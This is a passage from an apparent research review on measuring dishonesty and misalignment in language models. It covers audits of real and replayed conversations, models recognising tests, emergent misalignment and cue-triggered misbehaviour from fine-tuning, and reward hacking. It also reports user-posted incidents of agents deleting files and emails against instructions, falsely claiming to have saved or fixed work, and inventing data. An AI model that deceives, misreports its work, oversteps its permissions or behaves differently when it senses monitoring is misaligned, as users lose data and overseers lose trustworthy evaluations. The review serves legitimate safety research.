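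An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new kind probably occurs in fewer than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the sample would be expected to contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is only about 0.5%. They allow for up to ten unknown kinds, which raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. They assume that the audit will always detect a behaviour that appears ten or more times, but give little evidence for this beyond the calculator case.

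### Do models recognise replayed conversations as tests?

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya write. Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, since real users wrote them.

To check, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real use, in simulated deployment and in a range of conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as ordinary use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of simulated traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled were often from users trying out the model or asking for help with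 school assignments.

A model may be able to identify a test when asked without thinking about it while answering, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought for remarks about an alignment test. They found such remarks in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming, 0.018% of real replies and 0.007% of simulated ones. The first figure comes mostly from a single test on sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the researchers found no such remarks, even though the detector could identify almost every run as a test.

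A broader measure counts any reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the model. Such reasoning appeared in 61.9% of the scheming runs and 76.0% of the reward-hacking test runs, but in only 0.12% of real replies and 0.076% of simulated ones.

These results are a good reason to trust replayed conversations more than invented scenarios for estimating everyday rates. They don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved better in the conventional tests because it recognised them as tests, since the tasks and incentives in those tests were also different.

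### What the random samples leave out

Some of the graders, such as the one for fabricated facts, depend on the model's chain of thought. If a later model reasoned less openly or left out the step that reveals a fabrication, its measured rate of fabricated facts could fall while its honesty stayed the same. Williams and colleagues think models' reasoning is generally revealing enough today but warn that this may not last.

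Simulating agents is difficult because their work depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the developer can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems. Instead, another language model imitated the tools. It had the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

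They tested this set-up on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. A separate model saw a real run and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real runs. The method therefore looks workable for agents, at least where the developer has a full record of the code. Jobs that depend on other people's replies or on a changing website would be harder to reconstruct.

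A more basic problem is that random samples can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method in these experiments can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even a million clean replies would rule out only rates above about three in a million. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a product that gives a billion replies would produce about 100 such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, but they note that even this would not help if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations don't elicit.

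### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

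The average forecast from WildChat data, which was two or three years old, was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were still useful, since they identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar comparison with five models and 19 categories. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An estimate of 10 per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate of 1 or 100 per 100,000. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, however, the rate in WildChat was similar to the real rate.

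WildChat is least reliable for the behaviours that matter most here. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories as closely tied to work with tools: fabricated facts, overstated completion, hidden uncertainty, misreported tool results, calculator hacking and imaginary background work. These are all the falsehoods in the table except claimed real-world experiences. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, and a few near-zero rates may have inflated it, since a ratio becomes very large when one of its terms is close to zero. But forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, designed for rare events.

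The conversations themselves partly explain this. About two thirds of those in the sample contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so the model has no tool results to misreport in them.

Outsiders also lack access to the models' raw reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned conduct was a factor of 2.5 when graders could see the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For many kinds of falsehood, the choice of conversations may therefore matter more than access to the reasoning.

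### Incidents that users post

Users notice some misconduct, and a few publish reports of it. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such cases between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They count both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. An agent that openly deletes a user's files against instructions can therefore count without deceiving anyone.

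To enter the collection, a post had to mention AI, contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and include a word that suggested scheming or alarm. The search used more than 1,000 keywords, including variations on "lie", "fake", "sabotage" and "without permission", but also "problem", "scary" and "wtf". It returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420.

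Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot of behaviour for which an innocent explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one, but it also means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or the credibility is in some doubt. The researchers instructed the model to choose the lower score in unclear cases. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the researchers merged reports of the same event to get 698 incidents. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

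Some of the incidents involve familiar kinds of falsehood but had worse consequences. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 said it had saved files to disk, and confirmed this when the user asked, but it had not, and the user lost the data. Another coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault, then invented data to make the repair look successful. For months, Grok, xAI's chatbot, described review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. If the posts are genuine, these cases show that AI systems also overstate what they have completed and invent results outside tests, sometimes harming the user.

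The evidence is weaker for many of the others. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, and only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest-scoring incident, at 8, involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The post was hostile but not obviously deceptive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that incompetence may better explain the more severe harms in their collection, such as deleted databases. They also acknowledge that users can fake screenshots or misunderstand what happened. In several cases the evidence includes the AI's own confession under questioning, which is unreliable because a model may agree with a false accusation.

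### Why 698 out of 183,420 is not a rate of misconduct

The 183,420 posts are those left after a search for complaints about AI, not a sample of conversations, so dividing 698 by 183,420 (0.38%) doesn't give the rate of incidents in ordinary use. If the researchers had skipped that first screening and found the same incidents, the share would have been 698 out of 3,391,950, or 0.02%, about 18 times lower with no change in how the AI systems behaved. The researchers also merged duplicate reports for the 698 but not for the 183,420, so the two numbers count different things.

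Calculating a true rate requires the number of interactions in which an AI system could have misbehaved, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't supply it. They think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because most people who encounter such behaviour don't recognise it, don't report it or can't share it for confidentiality reasons. The measured rates from ChatGPT support this view. At 206.8 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would produce 698 invented or misreported tool results in about 340,000 replies.

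Some of the high-scoring posts may also be false positives. The researchers compared the scoring model with two human experts on 52 posts. The model's scores agreed with the experts' joint scores (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other (0.70). This is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small false-positive rate. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false positives.

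The selection also favours certain kinds of incident. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, so coding agents probably appear more often than assistants in schools or hospitals. Users tend to post what is dramatic and easy to show in a screenshot, such as a deleted folder, rather than a slightly overconfident summary. Many incident databases depend on news reports, which favour cases that are new, emotional or deadly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their incidents in the best-known database. Someone who learned about AI deception only from these sources would overestimate how much of it is dramatic.

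### What could have produced the rise

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The researchers conclude that a general increase in discussion does not explain the rise. Using a statistical model, they estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. After adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post, the estimate works out to about 27% a month, so a substantial part of the growth coincided with an increase in posting.

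The remaining growth still need not mean that AI systems became more inclined to misbehave. The number of incidents found is roughly a product of five quantities:

incidents found = N × q × d × r × s,

where N is the number of interactions with AI systems, q is the share that involve misconduct, d is the share of misconduct that users notice, r is the share of noticed cases that they post with evidence, and s is the share of those posts that the search and scoring pick up. If N, d, r and s each rose by half while q stayed the same, the count would rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. That is slightly more than the observed increase, with no change in how often the systems misbehave.

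Each of these changes is plausible for the winter of 2025–26. Developers released several agents that were more capable than earlier ones, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, first appeared in November 2025. Giving an agent access to files and email creates new opportunities for misconduct, and users are more likely to notice the resulting damage than a slightly false answer in a chat. A widely shared story about deleted emails may have prompted others to post their own stories. Comparing the incidents with the general volume of complaints only partly corrects for these changes, because agents may produce more well-documented incidents per complaint than chatbots do.

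The share of misconduct, q, may also have risen. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to break a rule or misreport its work, even if it is no more likely to do so at each step. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use, changed reporting and changed tendencies as possible causes, but don't claim to separate their effects.

The ChatGPT measurements have a denominator, and they cover part of the same period. The seven falsehood rates combined rose by about 22% between GPT-5.2, sampled in December and January, and GPT-5.4, sampled in March. That is much less than a fivefold rise, but the sample excludes Codex and other coding agents, which are involved in many of the incidents on X. To test whether agents are becoming less honest, a developer would have to publish the same kind of rate for its agents, such as the number of false reports per 100,000 completed tasks,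 for successive models.

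## Training experiments: whether narrow dishonesty spreads

An auditor who finds two kinds of lie in the same released model can't tell from the transcripts whether they have a common cause. Researchers can study causes by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on examples of one kind of falsehood, then measuring its honesty on unrelated tasks. If the model becomes less honest on those tasks too, the trained habit and the new dishonesty share some cause inside the model. If it doesn't, the model has probably learned only a narrow habit.

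A model trained on false answers has to be compared with a copy trained on the same material with true answers, because any fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on the MASK items about statistics. Its honesty score was 50% originally, 9.4% after training on correct mathematics and 2.1% after training on badly wrong mathematics. Compared with the original model, training on wrong mathematics seems to have lowered the score by 48 percentage points, but training on correct mathematics lowered it by 41.

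### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it behave badly in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious advice, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

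Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Since the insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, the researchers suggest that the spread depends on the assistant's apparent intent and not only on what it writes.

The 20% figure is the rate of harmful answers, not lies, because the grading model scored answers for harm. Betley and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models were more willing to deceive and did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The experiment therefore shows that one narrow kind of misconduct can spread to many others, including dishonesty. But delivering sabotaged code without a warning is much worse than falsely claiming to have searched the web, so the milder habit might spread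 less.

### Small doses of bad advice

Hu and colleagues measured the effect on honesty more directly. They fine-tuned small open models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and compared each with a copy trained on correct material. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, training on wrong mathematics lowered the honesty score on one part of MASK from 56.9% to 34.3%. On DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning and beliefs, training on seriously wrong medical advice raised the deception rate from 22.2% to 34.5%. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even though the test has only about 180 items.

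Other results went the opposite way. After training on wrong medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score rose from 86% to 98% on the MASK items that ask for disinformation, though it fell from 74% to 32% on those that supply the model with facts. A general tendency to lie should have lowered both scores. Perhaps a model that has learned to give bad answers also writes disinformation badly, and the benchmark counts that as honesty. Training on false answers may also change a model's replies to neutral questions, which MASK uses to infer its beliefs.

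The researchers mixed wrong medical advice into 10,000 ordinary training examples to find out how little of it would make a model less honest. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's honesty scores on three parts of MASK.

| Share of bad examples | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8% | 48.0% | 70.8% |
| 0% (control) | 62.8% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| 1% | 50.4% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
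| 2% | 43.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% |
| 5% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 39.2% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 35.8% | 28.8% | 21.9% |

When 1% of the training examples (about 100) were bad, the score on provided facts was 12 points below the control but still above that of the original model. That 1% lowered the disinformation score as much as 30% did, but made no difference to the statistics score. Qwen2.5-7B was more sensitive on provided facts, where 1% lowered its score by a quarter compared with the original model and by more than 30% compared with the control.

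Hu and colleagues found a less reliable effect of dose on DeceptionBench. Qwen2.5-7B's deception rate rose from 18.9% in the control to 26.3% when 20% of the examples were bad. With a different set of ordinary examples, the control's rate was 25.2%, and no dose from 2% to 50% raised it noticeably. With about 180 items, chance alone can easily shift a rate by six points. The study is decent evidence that a small amount of bad advice can make small models less honest on some tests, but it doesn't establish 1% as a general threshold. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment with insecure code in which misalignment spread only when at least 75% of the examples were bad.

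Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to how an assistant might pick up trivial falsehoods in practice. Language models played therapy clients, some of whom had biased views and rated the assistant's replies accordingly. The researchers then trained the assistant on the highest-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% with no biased clients, 30.5% when a tenth were biased, and 36.5% when all were. The first increase could be chance. The larger one is more suggestive, though simulated clients may reward different things from real ones.

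### Reward hacking and hidden triggers

Calculator hacking, the false claim to have searched the web, is a form of reward hacking, so experiments on reward hacking are especially relevant to trivial lies. Anthropic published one in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes its main results. In a set-up based on Anthropic's production training, the models learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. They then showed misalignment in tests unrelated to the original hacks. Ordinary safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

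Anthropic's researchers also tried telling the model during training that hacking was allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread by 75% to 90%. They argue that a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association. This result supports Betley and colleagues' idea about intent, since the prompt changed what the hacking meant without changing what the training rewarded. Anthropic has begun using the technique in training Claude.

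Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies can hide misalignment rather than remove it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when its instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. In another experiment, the only bad training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

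The same thing happened with trivial lies. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on its own confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. When that prompt was present after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned preparing a class. Training on such code had seemed harmless in the original study.

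These models misbehave across many subjects but only after certain cues, so they fit neither the general disposition nor the narrow habit in the earlier Bayesian example. An auditor who reads 60 clean document summaries learns little about such a model if none of the summaries contains the cue.

### Falsehoods that barely spread

In July 2026, two researchers reported an experiment in which training on falsehoods had almost no effect on honesty elsewhere. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to infer each author's gender from the text, explain its reasoning and commit to an answer. The blog collection records the authors' real genders, and 29% of the model's answers were wrong.

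They made two pairs of training sets from this material. In the first pair, one set contained the transcripts with right answers and the other contained those with wrong answers. In the second pair, one set contained the 284 correct transcripts and the other contained the same transcripts with only the final answer reversed, so that the reasoning might point to a woman but the answer was "male". They trained a copy of the model on each set and tested the copies on unrelated matters. The main test had 90 questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and a grader scored how far each answer adopted the government's framing or avoided the question.

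All four copies used the government's framing about 14 percentage points less than the original model, whether they were trained on true or false answers. The result was the same for Gemma 3 27B. Without the copies trained on true answers, the researchers might have concluded that training on falsehoods makes a model more honest.

The model might not have known that its wrong answers were wrong, which would make them errors rather than lies. To address this, the researchers collected 16 answers to each post and kept 34 that were persuasive but false. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the author's gender from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. For these 34 posts, the probe was right 74% of the time. Training on these answers increased the government's framing, which no other version had done, but did not change how often the model lied under pressure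 on MASK.

This is useful evidence against the idea that any falsehood in training makes a model generally dishonest, but it has considerable limits. The experiment used mid-sized models and one kind of task, and the researchers did not run all their tests on the version trained on the 34 persuasive falsehoods, which matters most. The probe was right in 25 of 34 cases, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%. It also learned from the correct labels, so it may have picked up information that the model never uses. If a model's beliefs are what it says under neutral questioning, the working definition used earlier, many of the 34 answers may not have been lies.

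### Does the model have to know that it is doing wrong?

One possible explanation for these differing findings is that dishonesty spreads when the model represents an act as wrongdoing, but stays local when the model only learns to give one kind of answer to one kind of question. The model would then learn wrong guesses about a blogger's gender as a pattern, but represent writing unrequested insecure code as wrongdoing. The effect of permission in Anthropic's study fits this explanation well.

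The gender experiment tested this idea by using two different prompts. One described the model as an expert who infers facts about authors from their writing. The other described it as a deceiver who secretly knows the author's gender and has to argue for the wrong one. If the idea were right, dishonesty should have spread further with the deceiver prompt, but the results showed no consistent direction.

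This failure is only weak evidence against the idea. The deceiver prompt labelled the act as deception, which should increase the spread, but it also assigned the deception as a task, much as an inoculation prompt does, which should reduce the spread. A better test would use the same false answers with two prompts, one that forbids lying and one that explicitly permits it.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested the related idea that the effect depends on whether the model disbelieves the answers it learns to give. The researchers produced false answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and had a language model rewrite them several times to make them more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels, from nearly correct to nonsensical, and trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers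 to Betley and colleagues' questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned the trained copy became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every subject.

None of the training answers was harmful, so the misalignment didn't come from examples of harm. After training, the models stated wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. The nonsensical answers may instead teach a broader rule, such as "answer badly", which would produce bad advice even if the models' beliefs played no part.

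Their second experiment deals with part of this objection by keeping the falsehood fixed. For each of 12 facts, they produced two sets of training conversations that asserted the same false outcome. For the first set, they prompted the writing model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they prompted it with a description of a world in which the falsehood was true. They then trained models on the conversations without the prompts. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was higher when a probe indicated more strongly that the model still held the true version (a correlation of 0.96, excluding one outlier about Pluto).

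Belief is probably not the whole explanation. Two models that still believed the truth equally strongly could differ in misalignment depending on which set they had learned from, so something else in the wording also mattered. But the results suggest why the gender experiment found so little. A model can be sure that a sum is wrong but can only guess a blogger's gender, and if spread increases with disbelief, half-believed answers should cause little of it. The experiments also measured different outcomes, with one mostly counting harmful answers and the other focusing on honesty. A useful next experiment would train a model on answers it firmly disbelieves and then test whether it lies more on MASK.

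The pattern that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found is somewhat worrying when applied to trivial lies in released models. A model that registers its own tool calls should strongly disbelieve a false claim that it searched the web. Rewarding such claims in training would then be more like training on the wrong sums than on the gender guesses.

### A change of character

A widely discussed explanation for why training on wrong arithmetic can lead to malicious advice is that training changes the character the model plays. Fine-tuning favours whichever character would be most likely to produce the training examples. A helpful assistant would rarely hand over sabotaged code without a warning, so examples of this make a malicious character more probable, and that character would behave badly in other ways too. If the user asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would also write it, so those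 examples don't favour a malicious character. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises a proposal by Su and colleagues that LLMs maintain the character they play as a hidden variable that influences many answers at once.

Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthens and that unrelated requests then activate. In related studies, researchers changed how misaligned a model was by adding such patterns to its activity or subtracting them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened on the proposed cause.

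Models also describe themselves differently after such training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the models' worst replies rose from 0.07 to 0.71, and the models rated themselves as much more harmful, dishonest and evil. However, a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might also answer wrongly when asked whether it is good or evil. This objection applies less to models trained on insecure code. They also rated themselves as worse, but the change was smaller, and they chose harmful intentions far less often (0.19, compared with 0.92 for the trivia models).

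When the researchers retrained the trivia models on correct answers, the self-ratings fell to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. An auditor who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retrained models much safer than they were.

Training aimed directly at character can also make a model more deceptive. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned towards narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism told more deceptive lies in a separate task, with an average score of 1.44 compared with 1.03 for the original models. This result does not show that training on a small lie changes a model's character.

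Different kinds of dishonesty might also share a cause that is more mechanical than a character. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that move information between words) involved when a model agrees with a user's false claim and when it lies on instruction. It ranked the heads by their importance to each task, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 in seven models. But the same heads also help judge whether a statement is true, which a model may need to do in both tasks. The overlap could therefore come from recognising the truth rather than from a shared tendency to be dishonest.

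Other measurements suggest the overlap is only partial. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of true and false statement worked well on several others, but failed to detect lies told to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. A model may have some common representation of truth alongside others specific to particular kinds of lie.

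### From trained models to released ones

These experiments estimate how likely a model is to misbehave broadly after someone deliberately trains it on concentrated bad examples. An auditor who has caught a released model in a lie instead needs to know how likely the model is to have a general tendency to lie, given that it told this one. Released models learn from far more varied material and usually receive safety training as well. How far dishonesty extends beyond one lie may also depend on what caused that lie, which the auditor rarely knows.

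The strongest form of emergent misalignment would be easy to notice. If a model gave misaligned answers to 20% of Betley and colleagues' questions, it would have only about a 4% chance of giving 14 answers in a row with none misaligned. A released model that passes a few dozen such questions almost certainly lacks a tendency that strong, at least without special cues, even if it often claims to have run searches it never ran.

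A weaker tendency tied to a cue is much harder to rule out. Dubiński and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared in ordinary tests but still occurred 0.41% of the time when the instructions resembled the insecure-code examples. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate would take more than 700 clean answers, all with the right cue present. An auditor who has caught a false claim about a web search has at least one candidate cue, and can test it by asking about unrelated matters just after the model has used its browser.

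A developer that suspects a particular reward caused the false claims can test this more directly by training two copies of the model. One copy is trained with the original reward, and the other earns it only for truthful reports. The developer can then compare the two copies' honesty on tasks that involve no web search.

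## Whether behaviour in one test predicts behaviour in another

If a model has a general tendency to deceive, its score on one honesty test should help to predict its scores on unrelated ones. Capability complicates the comparison. More capable models may understand the tests better, and their developers may also have given them more safety training, so two tests can rank models alike without any shared honesty behind the scores. A partial correlation allows for this. If two tests have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other, and of r₁c and r₂c with a measure of capability, the correlation left after removing capability is

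(r₁₂ − r₁c r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)).

Suppose two honesty tests have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with capability. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between the tests to 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02, so capability would explain nearly all of the agreement between them.

### Scores across many models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single general tendency. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, strategic deception and long-term sabotage. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. One weighted sum of the scores, the general factor, accounted for 60.2% of the variation among models, and the next largest factor accounted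 for 7.8%. Strategic deception was the behaviour most closely related to the general factor (0.963), while self-preservation had a weak negative relationship with it (−0.113).

The general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability among the 19 models that had a capability score. A typical behaviour has a correlation of about 0.78 with the factor (the square root of 0.602), and therefore about 0.56 with capability if the factor is the only link between them. By a rough calculation, controlling for capability then lowers the average correlation between behaviours from 0.54 to about 0.33. The behaviours would still be associated, but one would account for only about a tenth of the variation in another.

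Petrova and Burden warn that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours, and that developers may have trained against many faults at once, which would produce the same pattern without any unified trait. The scoring is another possible cause, because a model's generally pleasing manner could have led the judge to raise all its scores together. The judge's scores correlated well with people's on 50 scenarios (0.84), but its agreement with them about which specific faults a conversation contained was poor (0.11, where 1 is perfect).

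*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a much weaker association. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was 0.107. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 0.029, so the tests do have something in common, but a correlation of 0.107 means that one test accounts for only about 1% of the variation in another. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 50 such tests would still rank models reliably, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86.

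The two results may differ because the first study compared developers whose models vary widely, while the second compared one developer's models on tests with different formats and graders. If so, a good score on one test is a fair reason to prefer one developer's models to another's, but it is a poor predictor of which of a single developer's models will do best on a different test.

How strictly a model refuses harmful requests seems to be largely unrelated to how truthful it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation but that an adequate description of the results needed three. The factor that included TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.01 with strictness in refusing. TruthfulQA tests accuracy more than lying, so this doesn't settle whether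 lying is also unrelated to refusal.

*DecepEval* (2026) measures deception itself, in nine leading models and 28 professional scenarios. Every model deceived more when given inducements to do so, and some that had deceived little under neutral conditions deceived so much more that the rankings reversed. GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump under pressure in *SWE-DeceptionBench*. With inducements, deception was more common in medical, legal and financial scenarios than in software tasks where running the code can expose a false claim. A developer who tested honesty only on such software tasks could therefore underestimate deception in medicine.

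### Ordinary chats and a high-stakes audit

The closest agreement between two tests comes from a comparison by Sheahan and Carroll. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of past conversations. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, which generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for serious misconduct such as deception, undermining human oversight and self-preservation. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

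Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Both methods may pick up a broad safety tendency, so that a model's small faults in everyday chat reflect its readiness to do something serious. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common minor faults, such as complying too readily, inventing facts and handling uncertainty badly. In that case, the two methods agree because they measure much the same faults, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misconduct. Someone could test which explanation is right by recalculating the Petri scores from only the most serious failures and comparing the rankings again.

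Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. The two sets of scores show a similar trend over time, so newer models may rank higher on both for unrelated reasons. The judge is an OpenAI model, and it may also score other OpenAI models more favourably. The order barely changed when the researchers used o3 instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Neither overall score measures honesty separately, and rankings on specific behaviours agree less well. Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each of 18 kinds of misconduct, once from WildChat and once from real ChatGPT use. The two rankings for each kind had an average rank correlation of 0.57. Each ranking included at most five models, so chance can greatly shift any one of these correlations.

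### Why a ranking does not predict one model's behaviour

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models in each test. Suppose three models misreport their work in 10%, 20% and 40% of coding tasks, and in 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04% of document summaries. The rank correlation is 1, but using the worst model's coding rate to predict its summary rate would give an estimate 1,000 times too high.

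A low correlation between two tests can also be misleading. Suppose three models lie in 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2% of coding tasks, and in 5.2%, 5.1% and 5.0% of summaries. The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible, although each model lies at almost the same rate in both tests. A correlation across models is informative only if the models differ enough, and these three hardly differ.

A buyer choosing between models can use a ranking, but an auditor who has caught one model in a lie needs to know how often it lies in other tasks. The auditor could estimate that from other models only if the relation between the rate in the test and the rate in other tasks is known, and the new model follows it. In the first example, dividing the coding rate by 1,000 would give the right estimate, but the next model might not follow the same relation.

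Changing a single model and repeating all the tests avoids some of these problems. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two copies of a model identically, except that 5% of one copy's training consisted of health conversations that rewarded good conduct, such as honesty and caution. This copy did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. It scored 0.663 rather than 0.595 for avoiding deception in its chain of thought, and 0.400 rather than 0.136 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks. Scores on these tests must share some cause that the training affected, even though scores on different alignment tests are only weakly correlated across OpenAI's released models. The experiment doesn't show how much of a model's dishonesty comes from that cause when the model hasn't had this training.

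### A scale for tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to predict a model's behaviour by placing the model and its tasks on the same scale. They adapt item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and university exams, to tendencies, which can hurt performance when they are too strong as well as when they are too weak.

The two-sided curve described earlier gives each task an ideal band between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. In full, the probability that a model with tendency θ succeeds is

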